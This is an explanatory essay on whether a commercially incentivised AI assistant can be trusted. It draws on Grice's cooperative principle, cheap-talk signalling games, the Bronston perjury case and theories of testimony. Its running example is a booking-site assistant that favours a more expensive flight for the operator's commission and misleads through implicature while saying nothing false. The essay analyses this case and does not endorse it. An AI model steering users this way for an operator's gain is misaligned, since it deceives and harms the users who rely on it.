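# Can an AI assistant's statements be trusted when its incentives differ from the user's?

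## What do we normally assume when someone tells us something?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and give advice, but they also have to earn money for the companies behind them. Usually a good answer serves both purposes, but the two can conflict. Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on a booking site which of two flights to take. Both go to the right city on the right day, but one costs nearly twice as much. The site's owner earns a commission on the more expensive ticket and has given the assistant instructions encouraging it to favour that airline. The assistant recommends the more expensive flight, and the traveller has to decide how much to trust the recommendation.

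Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, built an experiment around this situation, and it is not far from commercial practice. Google put advertising into the desktop version of its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that accompany search results, in May 2025. OpenAI began a pilot of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks the pilot was reportedly bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a study of how users can escape sponsored recommendations. Up to three parties have a stake in such a conversation: the developer, which trains the model; the operator, which deploys it with instructions of its own; and the user, who talks to it. (Developer and operator are often the same company.)

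Long before AI, people had to take advice from brokers, shopkeepers and others who stood to gain from a particular decision. Philosophers of language have approached this problem by asking what listeners take for granted when they interpret a remark, and economists by asking when a listener has good reason to believe one.

### Grice's cooperative principle

Listeners learn much from a remark that its words don't state. The philosopher Paul Grice gives the example of someone who asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and is told that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The last part literally means only that the friend has stayed out of prison, but most listeners would take it as a hint about his honesty. Grice coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way without saying it.

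Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained implicature by treating conversation as a joint effort. The people in it normally recognise some common purpose, and each expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that moment. Grice called this the cooperative principle. He divided it into four groups of maxims, and for each he found a counterpart in practical work:

- **Quality.** Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for. A person who is helping to bake a cake should pass the sugar when the recipe needs sugar, and not the salt.
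- **Quantity.** Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. If the job needs four screws, a helper hands over four, rather than two or six.
- **Relevance** (Grice's own name for it was "Relation"). Say what bears on the matter. A cook in the middle of mixing ingredients has no use for a good book.
- **Manner.** Be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity. A helper makes it plain what he is doing and gets on with it.

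In Grice's theory, these maxims mainly serve to license inferences, though they read like rules of good behaviour. Suppose a professor says that some of the students passed the exam. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* also uses this example. Her sentence would be true even if every student had passed, yet listeners conclude that some failed. Their inference can be reconstructed from the maxims. The professor has seen the results, so she knows whether everyone passed. If everyone had, the maxim of quantity would have called for "all", which is as short as "some" and more informative. Assuming she is cooperating, the best explanation for her using the weaker word is that "all" would have been false and so would have broken the maxim of quality.

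*Saying, meaning, and implicating*, a chapter on Grice's distinctions, quotes a passage from 1867 in which John Stuart Mill had already described this pattern. Mill observed that if I tell you I saw some of your children today, you may infer that I did not see them all, because I would probably have said so if I had. He added that the inference works only if you assume I must have known whether the children I saw were all of them.

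An inference of this kind is weaker than a logical deduction, and the speaker can cancel it. The professor can add "in fact, they all did" without contradicting herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* discusses another of Grice's examples, in which a driver complains of being low on petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a station around the corner. The driver infers that the station is open, because the remark would otherwise be pointless. If the passer-by adds "but I don't know whether it is open", the driver can no longer infer this.

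In each case the listener relies on the speaker to know the relevant facts and be willing to share what is useful. Mill made the first condition explicit. A conflict of interest threatens the second, which is easier to overlook. If the professor would rather hide how well the class did, her saying "some" is much weaker evidence about whether "all" is true.

Grice said listeners assume cooperation because people do cooperate, an answer he admitted was dull. They learn the habit in childhood, and telling the truth is easier than inventing lies. But he also wanted to show that the habit was reasonable. For a time he thought of conversation as something like a contract, comparable to two people repairing a car together. They share an immediate aim even if their ultimate aims conflict, as when each wants to drive off in the car and leave the other stranded. He gave up this idea because it did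 not fit quarrels or letter-writing. He then hoped to show that anyone who cares about exchanging information, or about influencing others and being influenced by them, has an interest in conversations that follow the maxims, but he was unsure whether he could. Philosophers still disagree about how much cooperation the principle demands and, in particular, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) notes, whether it requires any common goal beyond understanding and being understood.

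Grice added that listeners assume cooperation unless there are indications to the contrary. Some departures from the maxims are themselves such indications. When a speaker says "my lips are sealed", they have openly opted out, and nobody draws the usual conclusions from what follows. A speaker who breaks a maxim quietly gives no such warning and, Grice remarked, is liable to mislead.

When the assistant tells the traveller with two flights "I'd take the 9.40", the traveller will also assume that it has compared the flights by what matters to a passenger and that it knows of no cheaper one that would do as well. The product's name encourages these assumptions because, as Wu and colleagues point out, calling a chatbot an "assistant" already implies a cooperative relationship with the user. The commission would be a reason to doubt that the assistant is being cooperative, if the traveller knew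 about it.

### Truth, sincerity, misleading and credibility

The question "Can I trust this statement?" may be about any of four properties, and some can be present without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives examples for three of them.

A statement is true if it fits the facts, and sincere if the speaker believes it. A politician who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is sincere even if there are no such weapons. The reverse happens in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins but, to mislead the guards, tells them that Gris is in the cemetery. By bad luck, Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. Ibbieta's statement is true but insincere, and on the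 traditional definition it is also a lie, because that definition depends only on what the speaker believes and intends.

A statement can be true and sincere and still mislead the listener into a false belief. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, and Mary knows it, but she also had a date with him the night before. John will conclude that she has not seen him, by the reasoning Grice described, because her answer would be irrelevant unless it meant "no".

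Credibility, the last of the four, depends on what the listener knows about the speaker's interests. A claim is credible if those interests give the listener a reason to believe it. Imagine a human travel agent on commission who says that the cheaper airline often cancels its flights. Suppose that this is true, that the agent believes it, and that it leaves no false impression. A customer who knows about the commission still has little reason to believe it on the agent's word alone, because the agent would profit from saying the same thing if it were false. Now imagine a habitual liar in the passenger seat of your car who tells you that the bridge ahead has collapsed. You should brake. Whatever his character, he gains nothing from deceiving you about a bridge that he is about to cross himself. (He may be mistaken, of course; a credible claim can turn out false.)

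Sincerity is the hardest of these notions to apply to a machine, because only a speaker with beliefs can be sincere. Judging credibility requires less, since the listener only needs to know what tends to produce one answer rather than another. A language model's "incentive" is whatever its training, its instructions or its owner's revenue push its answers towards, whether or not the model wants anything.

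### The signalling game

Economists and philosophers study credibility with a small model called the signalling game. Its players are a speaker and a listener, whom economists call the sender and the receiver. The speaker observes a fact, called the state, that the listener cannot see. The speaker then sends a message, the listener chooses an action, and both receive payoffs, which are numbers representing how well each has done. In the opening case, the state is which flight suits the traveller better, the message is the recommendation, and the action is the booking. A strategy is a complete plan of which message the speaker will send in each state, or which action the listener will take after each message.

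Messages differ in how much the sender risks by lying. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, compares a framed degree in a doctor's office with a telephone message from an old friend. A doctor who forged the degree would face heavy penalties, but the phone message takes almost no effort to leave, and nothing forces it to match what the friend knows. Economists call messages like the second cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, stress that "cheap" means only that the words have no direct effect on anyone's payoff; they can still matter a great deal once a listener acts on them. An assistant's verdict that one flight "suits you better" is close to cheap talk, while the ticket price is not, because the traveller can look it up.

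The philosopher David Lewis introduced games of this kind with a story from the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston watches the British troops, the redcoats, and hangs lanterns in the belfry to tell Paul Revere what they are doing: none if they stay at home, one if they set out by land, two if by sea. Revere sees the lanterns and either goes home or rides out with the corresponding warning. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of theory and experiments, assigns payoffs to the story. In each cell below, the sexton's payoff comes first and Revere's second.

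| State | Revere goes home | Revere warns "by land" | Revere warns "by sea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redcoats stay at home | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Redcoats set out by land | 0, 0 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Redcoats set out by sea | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

(The real events were less tidy. According to the Paul Revere House (2016), the museum in Revere's old home, he knew before he left Boston that the troops were preparing to cross the river, and he had a friend, probably the sexton Robert Newman, set the signal as a warning to others.)

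The two numbers in every cell are the same, so whatever is good for one man is good for the other. Suppose they follow the agreed code and the redcoats set out by sea. If the sexton hung one lantern instead of two, Revere would warn of an attack by land, and both would get 0 instead of 8. Revere would lose just as much by ignoring a correct signal. Neither man can do better by changing only his own strategy, which makes their pair of strategies an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, Revere can trust the signal without believing that the sexton is honest, because a dishonest sexton with the same payoffs would hang the same lanterns.

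The choice of two lanterns to mean "by sea" is arbitrary. There are six ways to match three signals to three states, and any of them works equally well if both men use the same one. Lewis was interested in how people settle on a code, whether by agreement, by precedent, or because one option stands out. The definition of equilibrium doesn't explain this, and it also allows much worse outcomes. Suppose the sexton hangs lanterns at random and Revere ignores them. The sexton gains nothing by signalling accurately if Revere is going to ignore the signals, and Revere gains nothing by looking if they are random. This is also an equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. If all three states are equally likely, Revere guesses right one time in three, and each man's expected payoff is 8/3, or about 2.7, compared with 8 under the code. In an intermediate case, the sexton uses one signal for "home"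 and another for both "land" and "sea". Revere is then right two times in three, and the expected payoff is about 5.3.

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, so common interests make honest communication possible without guaranteeing it. Farrell and Rabin regard babbling as absurd when the players share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of words, rather than supposing that they are noise, and then judge whether to believe them by asking questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?" Revere can easily answer this question about the sexton, who wants him to think that the redcoats are coming by sea if and only if they are.

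Lewis's game is also a fair model of the conversations that Grice had in mind. Franke, de Jager and van Rooij (2009), in *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict*, note that theorists usually represent Gricean cooperation by giving speaker and hearer the same payoffs, which ensures that both prefer to cooperate. Once the payoffs differ, the speaker may want the listener to do something other than what is best for the listener. The speaker's bias, written *b*, is the difference between those two actions. Suppose a client would do best to put 10 per cent of her savings into a fund, but her adviser, who earns a fee on it, would like her to put in 15. The bias is then five percentage points. In the version of the model that economists use most often, the state is a number *t*, the listener's best action is *t* itself, and the speaker would prefer *t* + *b*, with *b* equal to zero in Lewis's game.

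That version usually assumes that the listener knows *b*. The client may well know about her adviser's fee, but a user of an AI assistant often doesn't know who pays whom.

Two flights don't lie on a scale, so no single number measures the bias in a choice between them, but it is easy to see when the operator's and traveller's interests conflict. If the cheaper flight would miss the traveller's connection, the more expensive one is better for both, and an honest recommendation costs the operator nothing. If the cheaper flight would do just as well, an honest recommendation loses the operator its commission. The operator then gains when the traveller gets the wrong message, whereas the sexton could never gain that way.

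## What does a statement convey when the speaker is not cooperating?

An adviser with a fee to earn can often mislead a client without saying anything false, because listeners infer much of the message themselves. On Grice's account, they do this by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. People usually infer hints and indirect answers even from someone they distrust, although Grice's account seems to imply that a listener who knows the speaker has other aims should stop at the literal words. Linguists and philosophers disagree about why people go further.

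To find out where the assumption of cooperation enters, Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, rewrote Grice's maxims as default rules, which hold unless something in the situation overrides them. Five of their rules matter here:

- **Rationality.** People normally act so as to achieve what they intend.
- **Sincerity.** Speakers normally believe what they say.
- **Quantity.** Speakers normally say as much as their aims in the conversation require.
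- **Competence.** If the listener thinks that the speaker believes something, the listener should normally believe it too.
- **Strong Cooperativity.** When one person's words reveal an aim, the other should normally adopt that aim.

### From "some" to "not all"

If the professor says "some passed" when someone asks whether all of the students did, the questioner can use these rules to infer "not all" in five steps.

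1. By Sincerity, the professor believes that some students passed.
2. The question revealed an aim, which was to find out whether all of them passed. By Strong Cooperativity, the professor adopts this aim.
3. By Rationality, her reply serves the aim, so it must settle the question one way or the other.
4. "All of them passed" would also have settled it, without breaking Quantity or Strong Cooperativity. She must have had a reason to avoid saying it, and the only rule left for it to break is Sincerity. So she doesn't believe that all of them passed.
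5. She has seen the results, so she must believe that some students failed. By Competence, the questioner should believe it too.

If the professor would rather hide how well the class did, the argument fails at step 2. She no longer shares the questioner's aim, so her reply need not settle the question, and she may have avoided "all" because it would have revealed the results. Step 1 can still hold if she is careful never to say anything false. The questioner can then rely on "some passed" but can't infer "not all".

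Asher and Lascarides agree that the rules imply this, but they think it describes listeners inaccurately. Their main example is a perjury case that reached the US Supreme Court.

### The Bronston case

Samuel Bronston owned a company that made films in Europe and at one point had 37 bank accounts in five countries. The company sought protection from its creditors in 1964. At a hearing about its assets two years later, a lawyer for one of the creditors asked Bronston, who was under oath, whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks. He said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," Bronston replied.

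This was true, but Bronston had also kept a large personal account in a Swiss bank for more than five years, according to *Tilting at Windmills* (Frey, 2003), a memoir by the lawyer who argued the government's side in the Supreme Court. The creditor's lawyer did not press the point.

Chief Justice Warren Burger reconstructed what the lawyer may have been thinking in a footnote to his opinion for the Court. Competent witnesses don't usually give irrelevant answers, so the lawyer may have assumed that Bronston's answer about the company's accounts was connected to the question about his own. An unspoken "I never had one myself" would connect the two. Grice would have explained the inference in much the same way.

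A jury convicted Bronston of perjury. A divided appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that a half-truth is perjury if a witness deliberately gives it in place of a proper answer and it amounts to a lie by implication. In January 1973 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The perjury statute applies to a witness who states what he does not believe, and Burger held that implying something is different from stating it. He granted that the inference might be reasonable in casual conversation, but in a hearing the lawyer could have cleared the matter up with one more question. He also worried that honest witnesses, who often give clumsy or unresponsive answers under pressure, might fear prosecution if juries could convict for an "intent to mislead". Frey recalls the justices repeatedly asking him why the lawyer had not followed up. He kept replying that Bronston had meant to deceive his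 creditors and had succeeded.

Another of Burger's footnotes largely confines the ruling to the courtroom. Fraud law does punish people who mislead by selecting true statements, because in those cases the speaker usually chooses and arranges what the listener hears, whereas in a hearing the lawyers and the presiding officer largely control what comes out. A customer taking advice from a salesman, or a traveller asking a booking site's assistant about flights, is closer to a fraud victim than to a cross-examining lawyer, and may not know which further question to ask.

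### Seeming cooperative and being cooperative

Asher and Lascarides argue that Grice's principles can't explain why anyone took Bronston's reply as a "no". If the questioner already suspects that Bronston had an account, he has no reason to think Bronston shares his aim of getting a truthful answer, and the reasoning stops at step 2. The reply should then seem no more like an answer to him than "I refuse to answer" or "I'm six feet tall", but it plainly does sound like an answer.

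They find the same pattern in the story about Valentino's mononucleosis. In their version the boyfriend is jealous and suspects the woman from the start. He still takes her answer as a "no", and he would have good reason to be angry if he learned the truth. His suspicion makes him less inclined to believe the answer, but he understands it as a trusting boyfriend would.

They therefore distinguish between being cooperative and seeming so. In their terms, a speaker has Gricean cooperativity if he really shares the other person's aims in the conversation. He has rhetorical cooperativity if he makes the moves a cooperative person would make, such as responding to a question with something that implies an answer or implies that he doesn't know. Bronston had only rhetorical cooperativity. A friend who hears "Let's go to the restaurant by car" and objects that there is no parking has only Gricean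 cooperativity, since she wants the same outing but rejects the proposal. A speaker can also have neither. When a reporter asked a senator's spokesman about suits that someone else might have bought for the senator, he twice replied that the senator had reported every gift he ever received, which misled nobody because it could not be taken for an answer.

On their theory, Bronston's reply counts as an answer because listeners expect each remark in a conversation to connect with an earlier one. Listeners normally treat whatever follows a question as an answer if the words allow it. They can do this without working out the speaker's motives, so they still do it when the speaker is an opponent.

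### Safe implicatures

Bronston could still have protested later that he never said he had no account. Asher and Lascarides call an implicature "safe" if the speaker could not plausibly deny committing himself to it. To test for safety, the listener considers what else the speaker could have said, especially whether he could have said the same thing plainly but didn't.

In Asher and Lascarides's model, the questioner doesn't know whether the witness likes to mislead or would rather not. The probability that he faces the misleading kind is *p*. If he treats the reply as a "no", he gains 2 with a straightforward witness and loses 2 with a misleading one. If he treats it as no answer, he gets 0. His expected gain from treating it as a "no" is therefore 2(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 2 − 4*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below one half. They think *p* is usually low, because a witness who dodges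 questions loses the goodwill of the judge and jury. So far, the questioner's interpretation is reasonable.

But Bronston could also have said "no", as he had a moment before. A misleading witness would almost never do that, since it would be a direct lie, while a straightforward witness often would. Bronston's avoidance of the word is therefore evidence that he was misleading. Suppose that 30 witnesses in every 100 are misleading and never say "no" in this position, and that three quarters of the other 70 do say it. Then 47.5 witnesses in 100 avoid the word, and 30 of them are misleading. This raises *p* from 30 to 63 per cent and lowers the expected gain from taking his answer to mean "no" from 0.8 to about −0.5, so the implicature fails the test.

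Asher and Lascarides give no such figures. They assume that *p* ends up above one half, and the verdict depends on that assumption. If only 10 witnesses in 100 were misleading to begin with, the same calculation would give 31 per cent, and the implicature would pass.

If Bronston had said "Only my company had an account", the implied "no" would have been safe. "Only" excludes everyone else under discussion, and the question was about Bronston himself, so he would have contradicted himself by later admitting to an account. The questioner might still have thought he was lying, because safety concerns what a speaker has committed himself to, not whether he should be believed. If a traveller asks an assistant whether there is a cheaper flight and it replies that the 9.40 is very popular, the implied "no" is unsafe, because the assistant could later mention a cheaper flight without contradicting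 itself.

Listeners can skip the test when they and the speaker want the same things. Asher and Lascarides call a conversation fully cooperative when the speakers have the intentions that normally go with what they say, so that someone who asks a question wants a true answer, and when each believes that whatever one of them prefers, the other normally prefers too. From these conditions and some general assumptions about rational action, they derive Sincerity, Competence and Cooperativity as defaults. They also prove the converse, that wherever these Gricean principles hold, the parties' preferences normally align. Lewis's signalling games, including the one with the lanterns, are a special case. Implicatures in fully cooperative conversations are normally both safe and credible.

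If this is right, a listener who assumes that a speaker follows Grice's maxims is also assuming something about the speaker's interests, whether or not he realises it. When he learns that their interests differ, he no longer has reason to expect the speaker to follow the maxims, including the maxim of truthfulness, unless something else provides one. For instance, the threat of a perjury charge can give a hostile witness his own reason to avoid a direct lie.

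### Working back from the remark to the motive

In *Quality and Quantity of Information Exchange*, van Rooy (2003) objected to Grice that people in a conversation have the same goals only in special cases. Franke and colleagues, including van Rooy (now spelled van Rooij), built a different account of uncooperative speech on this observation. In their account, the listener asks which beliefs and aims would make it rational for the speaker to say what she said.

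The idea comes from game theory's best-rationalization principle, under which a player should assume that the others are acting as rationally as their observed behaviour allows. Suppose two people are competing for a prize. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 2 and the other 0. If both yield, they get 1 each, and if both fight, they lose 2 each. Before they start, one of them publicly destroys something of her own worth 1. Her rival can make sense of this only if she means to fight and expects him to yield, which would leave her with 1. If she is going to fight, he does better to yield than to fight back, so her gesture may well work.

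The same question can be used to detect a misleading "some". Robert has baked cookies for the office, and one morning they are gone. His colleague Michael, who claims to be on a diet, has crumbs on his face and admits he ate some of them. Michael wants Robert to believe he didn't eat them all, whether or not that is true, while Robert wants to know the truth. In the table, Michael's payoff comes first.

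| State | Robert concludes "not all" | Robert concludes "all" |
|---|---|---|
| Michael ate some but not all | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Michael ate them all | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

A listener who thought Michael was indifferent and chose at random among true statements would infer from "some" that he probably didn't eat all the cookies. Such a speaker always says "some" if he ate only some, but says it only half the time if he ate them all, because "all" would then also be true. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, "some" makes "not all" twice as likely as "all". But Michael can predict this inference and exploit it by saying "some" in both cases. The remark is then equally rational whether he ate only some of the cookies or ate them all and hopes Robert will think he didn't, so Robert should learn nothing from it about whether any were left.

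Knowing the speaker's interests can also strengthen an inference. An interviewer asks an applicant for a job in Portugal whether he speaks Portuguese, and the applicant says that his wife does. He would have said "I do" if he could, so the interviewer can conclude that he doesn't. Bronston's answer has the same form, but the inference fails because Bronston had reason to avoid a truthful "yes".

A remark can also reveal that the speaker is holding back. Suppose someone asks "Where are you going?" and gets the answer "Out". The speaker obviously knows where she is going, and if she were willing to say, she would have given a more useful answer. The best explanation is that she doesn't want to tell. Critics of Grice had pointed to replies like this as a problem for his theory, because if listeners derive implicatures by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, they can hardly derive one whose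 content is that she isn't.

Franke and colleagues illustrate the inference with a listener who asks where a friend lives. The friend is equally likely to live in Cannes or Nice, and the speaker may or may not be willing to say which. A willing speaker names the town, while an unwilling one, who must still tell the truth, answers "somewhere in the South of France". Only unwilling speakers give the vague answer, so a listener who hears it can conclude that the speaker won't tell him. He then does better to drop the subject, which the model values at 0.7 when the speaker is unwilling, than to guess, which is worth 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong, for an average of 0.5.

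What a statement conveys depends on whether the listener is sure that the speaker knows the answer. If he thinks she may not know, a vague answer such as "somewhere in the South of France" will sound like honest ignorance, and a speaker who doesn't want to answer can use it to mislead him.

Asher and Lascarides object that Franke and colleagues don't spell out their principle formally, and that game theory generally requires the players to know each other's preferences, which people in conversation often don't. The second objection is more serious for anyone dealing with an unfamiliar adviser. Robert can see through Michael's answer because he knows about the diet. But the two theories largely answer different questions. Asher and Lascarides ask what a listener can hold a speaker to, and say outright that they have no account of when to believe him, which is the question that concerns Franke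 and colleagues. Robert may be entitled to complain that Michael's answer implied "not all" even though he would have been unwise to believe it.

### Is Strong Cooperativity too strong?

Many followers of Grice would object that Asher and Lascarides have refuted a theory Grice never held. Asher and Lascarides expect this objection and draw their version of it from the philosopher Mitchell Green, who argued in 1995 that people need to adopt a questioner's aim only as far as the purpose of the conversation requires. Green added that once someone asks a question, that purpose includes getting a complete answer from the other person if they can give one.

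Asher and Lascarides reply that this purpose is the questioner's, and that nothing makes the other person adopt it unless something like Strong Cooperativity holds. Green could treat it as a basic rule of conversation that people take replies to questions as answers. Asher and Lascarides would agree, but they point out that the maxims would then no longer explain why people do so. They also think the maxim of relevance is not enough by itself, since a comment on the question or half an answer would also be relevant.

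Grice's example of two people repairing a car doesn't help here, because they at least share an immediate aim. Bronston's questioner wanted to find out about Bronston's accounts, and Bronston did not share that aim. A follower of Grice might do better to say that listeners need only suppose that a speaker is presenting himself as cooperative. That would explain why Bronston's reply sounded like a "no", but the follower would then have to concede that a listener can't infer from a speaker's pretence of cooperation that what he implies is true.

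### Is telling the truth a strategic choice?

A more radical objection applies to all of these theorists. In their models, speakers tell the truth or mislead depending on which better serves their interests. Amadae (2018), in *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics*, rejects this picture and draws on the philosopher John Searle for an alternative. According to Searle, anyone who asserts that it is raining commits to its being true. Liars can exploit this commitment only because speakers in general vouch for what they say. If so, truthfulness is part of what makes assertion possible, and it is a mistake to treat it as an option to be chosen only when it serves the speaker's interests.

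Amadae illustrates the disagreement with two people who share a basement office. One knows it is raining but tells the other it isn't, hoping she will leave her umbrella for him to take. In a game-theoretic analysis, she should have worked out from his interests that he might lie, and afterwards she can only punish him. On Searle's and Grice's views, she can also object that he has broken a rule that binds anyone who makes assertions.

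Amadae also doubts that interests alone could sustain a language. In the philosopher Joseph Heath's example, a builder calls out "block" or "slab" and an assistant brings what he asks for. If the client starts paying the builder by the hour and the assistant by the job, the builder gains by sometimes calling for the wrong item, and the assistant can no longer tell from his words what he needs. Such conflicts are common, yet languages survive. Amadae notes that even Lewis, whose games assume common interests, ended up relying on people to be "habitually truthful".

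In reply to this last point, Franke and colleagues suggest that good advice earns a speaker standing in the community, and that listeners can take their questions elsewhere if the advice is bad. This gives self-interested speakers a reason to be truthful and helpful most of the time, though that reason may not be enough when they have a lot to gain from deception. As evidence, they say that in conversation listeners tend to check what speakers tell them, and speakers tend to compete to be heard. If information were a favour to be repaid, speakers would instead keep track of listeners who never gave anything back. They admit that their account of how language began is speculative.

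Searle may be right about what an assertion is, but a listener also has to judge whether a particular speaker will honour the commitment to truth. If lying depends on a general practice of truthfulness, not everyone can lie all the time, but that gives the woman in the basement no reason to believe what her colleague says about the rain today. A commitment to the truth of his words would not have stopped Bronston from misleading, since what he said was true. Amadae does not try to settle empirically which theory better describes how people talk, and argues mainly that game theory gives a poorer account of why people should be truthful.

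### Trusting by default

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about testimony, which is their term for learning something by being told it. Tyler Burge, in *Content Preservation* (1993), argued that people may accept what others present as true unless they have stronger reasons not to. In Burge's view, someone who speaks intelligibly is evidently drawing on reason, and one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's private interests. C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), based his case for default trust on the nature of language, much as Searle does for truthfulness. He reasoned that if people's reports seldom matched the facts, nobody could work out what their words meant, so any working language requires a good deal of testimony to be true.

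In *Against Gullibility* (1994), Elizabeth Fricker rejected any general right to trust. Fricker argued that even if most testimony is true, a listener is dealing with one speaker on one subject. He should watch for signs of whether the speaker is sincere and knows the subject, and he is gullible if he believes her without doing so.

These views lead to much the same advice when the listener knows about a conflict of interest. Burge and Coady treat the conflict as a reason that can override the default of believing what one is told. Fricker treats it as evidence against the speaker's sincerity, so the listener needs contrary evidence, such as a good record. The conflict does not discredit everything the speaker says on either view. A broker's fee for selling a fund is a reason to doubt her praise of the fund, but not what she says about unrelated matters.

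Burge and Fricker differ when the user doesn't know about the conflict of interest. Burge holds that people are entitled to believe what they are told unless they have reason to doubt it. If that applies to a booking site's assistant, a traveller who has no idea that it favours one airline is entitled to believe its recommendation, even if the advice turns out to be bad. It may not apply, because Burge's argument assumes a speaker who is guided by reason, and it is debatable whether a language model qualifies. For Fricker, the traveller's entitlement depends on what she has noticed about this particular adviser, and a few fluent sentences on a screen offer little of what people normally use to judge a stranger's sincerity.

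## When is a claim credible if lying costs nothing?

A user who can't judge an assistant's sincerity may still work out whether it gains anything by lying. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco, that wants to hire her. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job for someone of high ability and an undemanding one for someone of low ability. An able person would get bored in the undemanding job and do it badly. Rayco can't check what Sally says about herself, and she faces no penalty for lying.

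### Two job interviews

In the first version of the game, Sally wants the job that suits her. Her payoff comes first in each cell and Rayco's second.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Sally says nothing, Rayco's best choice is to offer her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. If she truthfully says which job suits her and Rayco believes her, Rayco's average payoff rises to 2 and hers rises from 0.5 to 1.5. If she lied and Rayco believed her, she would get the wrong job, which is worth nothing to her. Rayco can therefore believe her, even if it thinks she lies whenever lying benefits her.

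In the second version, the demanding job pays better and Rayco has trouble monitoring how well anyone does it. Sally now wants that job whatever her ability, which changes one cell of the table.

| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally will now say "my ability is high" whether or not it is, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim and offers her the undemanding job. This is worst for Sally if her ability really is high. She and Rayco would then both do better if she had the demanding job, but she can't get it by telling the truth, because she would say the same thing if her ability were low.

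Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. In the first version, "my ability is high" and "my ability is low" both meet this condition. In the second, neither does, because Sally wants Rayco to believe that her ability is high even when it is low.

For a listener, the first of these failures is much worse than the second. Tikitu de Jager, in the blog post *iterated beer response* (2008), compares "I owe you money", which is credible, with "You owe me money", which is not, because the speaker would be happy for you to believe it even if it were false. "I owe you money" may not be self-signalling, since a debtor might prefer you to forget the debt, but nobody has a reason to say it falsely. Similarly, Rayco could safely believe "my ability is low", though Sally has nothing to gain by saying it. If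 an assistant's operator earns a commission on the more expensive flight and the assistant recommends the cheaper one, the commission is no reason to doubt the recommendation.

Farrell and Rabin also describe an intermediate case, in which Sally wants Rayco to overrate her only slightly and vague claims can still carry some information.

### A salesman who only wants a sale

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found that a speaker who wants the same thing regardless of the facts can still gain credibility by "degrading self-serving information". Sally's second game seems to show that talk from such a speaker is always useless. In lecture slides from 2007, Sobel similarly said that cheap talk is meaningful only if speakers who know different things want different responses, and concluded that this rules out cheap talk about quality.

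In an invented example, a shop sells two cameras, A and B, and exactly one of them suits the customer. The salesman knows which one, but the customer thinks each is equally likely to be right. She gains 1 if she buys the right camera, loses 2 if she buys the wrong one, and gets 0 if she leaves without buying. Without advice, buying either camera would lose her 0.5 on average, so she leaves.

If the salesman earns the same commission on both cameras, he has no reason to mislead a customer, and she can follow his advice. Now suppose he earns 2 on camera A and only 1 on camera B. If customers always followed his advice, he would always recommend A. But his advice can still be informative if customers trust a recommendation of A less than a recommendation of B. Suppose he recommends A whenever it is right for the customer, and also half the time when B is right. A customer who hears "A" is then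 only two-thirds sure that A is right, and buying it is exactly as good for her as leaving. Suppose she buys it half the time. Customers always buy B when he recommends it, so either recommendation earns him 1 on average, and he has no reason to change what he recommends. On average he earns 1 and the customer gains 0.25, whereas both would get 0 without a sale.

The salesman can do this because he has a second claim available, which earns less per sale but which customers trust more. Sally is hoping for only one job, so if a remark improved her chance of getting it, she would always make that remark, whatever her ability.

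### The right to silence

A speaker with no reason to lie may still prefer to say nothing. In another of Farrell and Rabin's games, Sally knows which of two jobs is efficient. Rayco can hire her to do Job 1 or Job 2, or pay her more to be a manager who chooses the job herself.

| Sally's knowledge | Job 1 | Job 2 | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 is efficient | 2, 5 | 1, −2 | 3, 3 |
| Task 2 is efficient | 1, −2 | 2, 5 | 3, 3 |

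If Rayco knew which task was efficient, it would hire her for that job, and it would get 5 while she got 2. If it doesn't know, either job would give it 1.5 on average, so it makes her a manager and both get 3.

This game has an equilibrium in which Sally reveals the efficient task before Rayco hires her, but Farrell and Rabin think it implausible. Sally would do better by saying "I won't tell you until you've hired me", and she can do so unless Rayco treats everything she could say, including this, as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin call that logically consistent but "weird". People who share a language may disbelieve each other, but they usually understand a plain refusal. Rayco also has no reason to read a hint into the refusal, because Sally wants to keep her secret whichever task is efficient. Rayco might threaten to put her in Job 1 unless she asks for Job 2, but carrying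 out the threat after she refused would cost it money.

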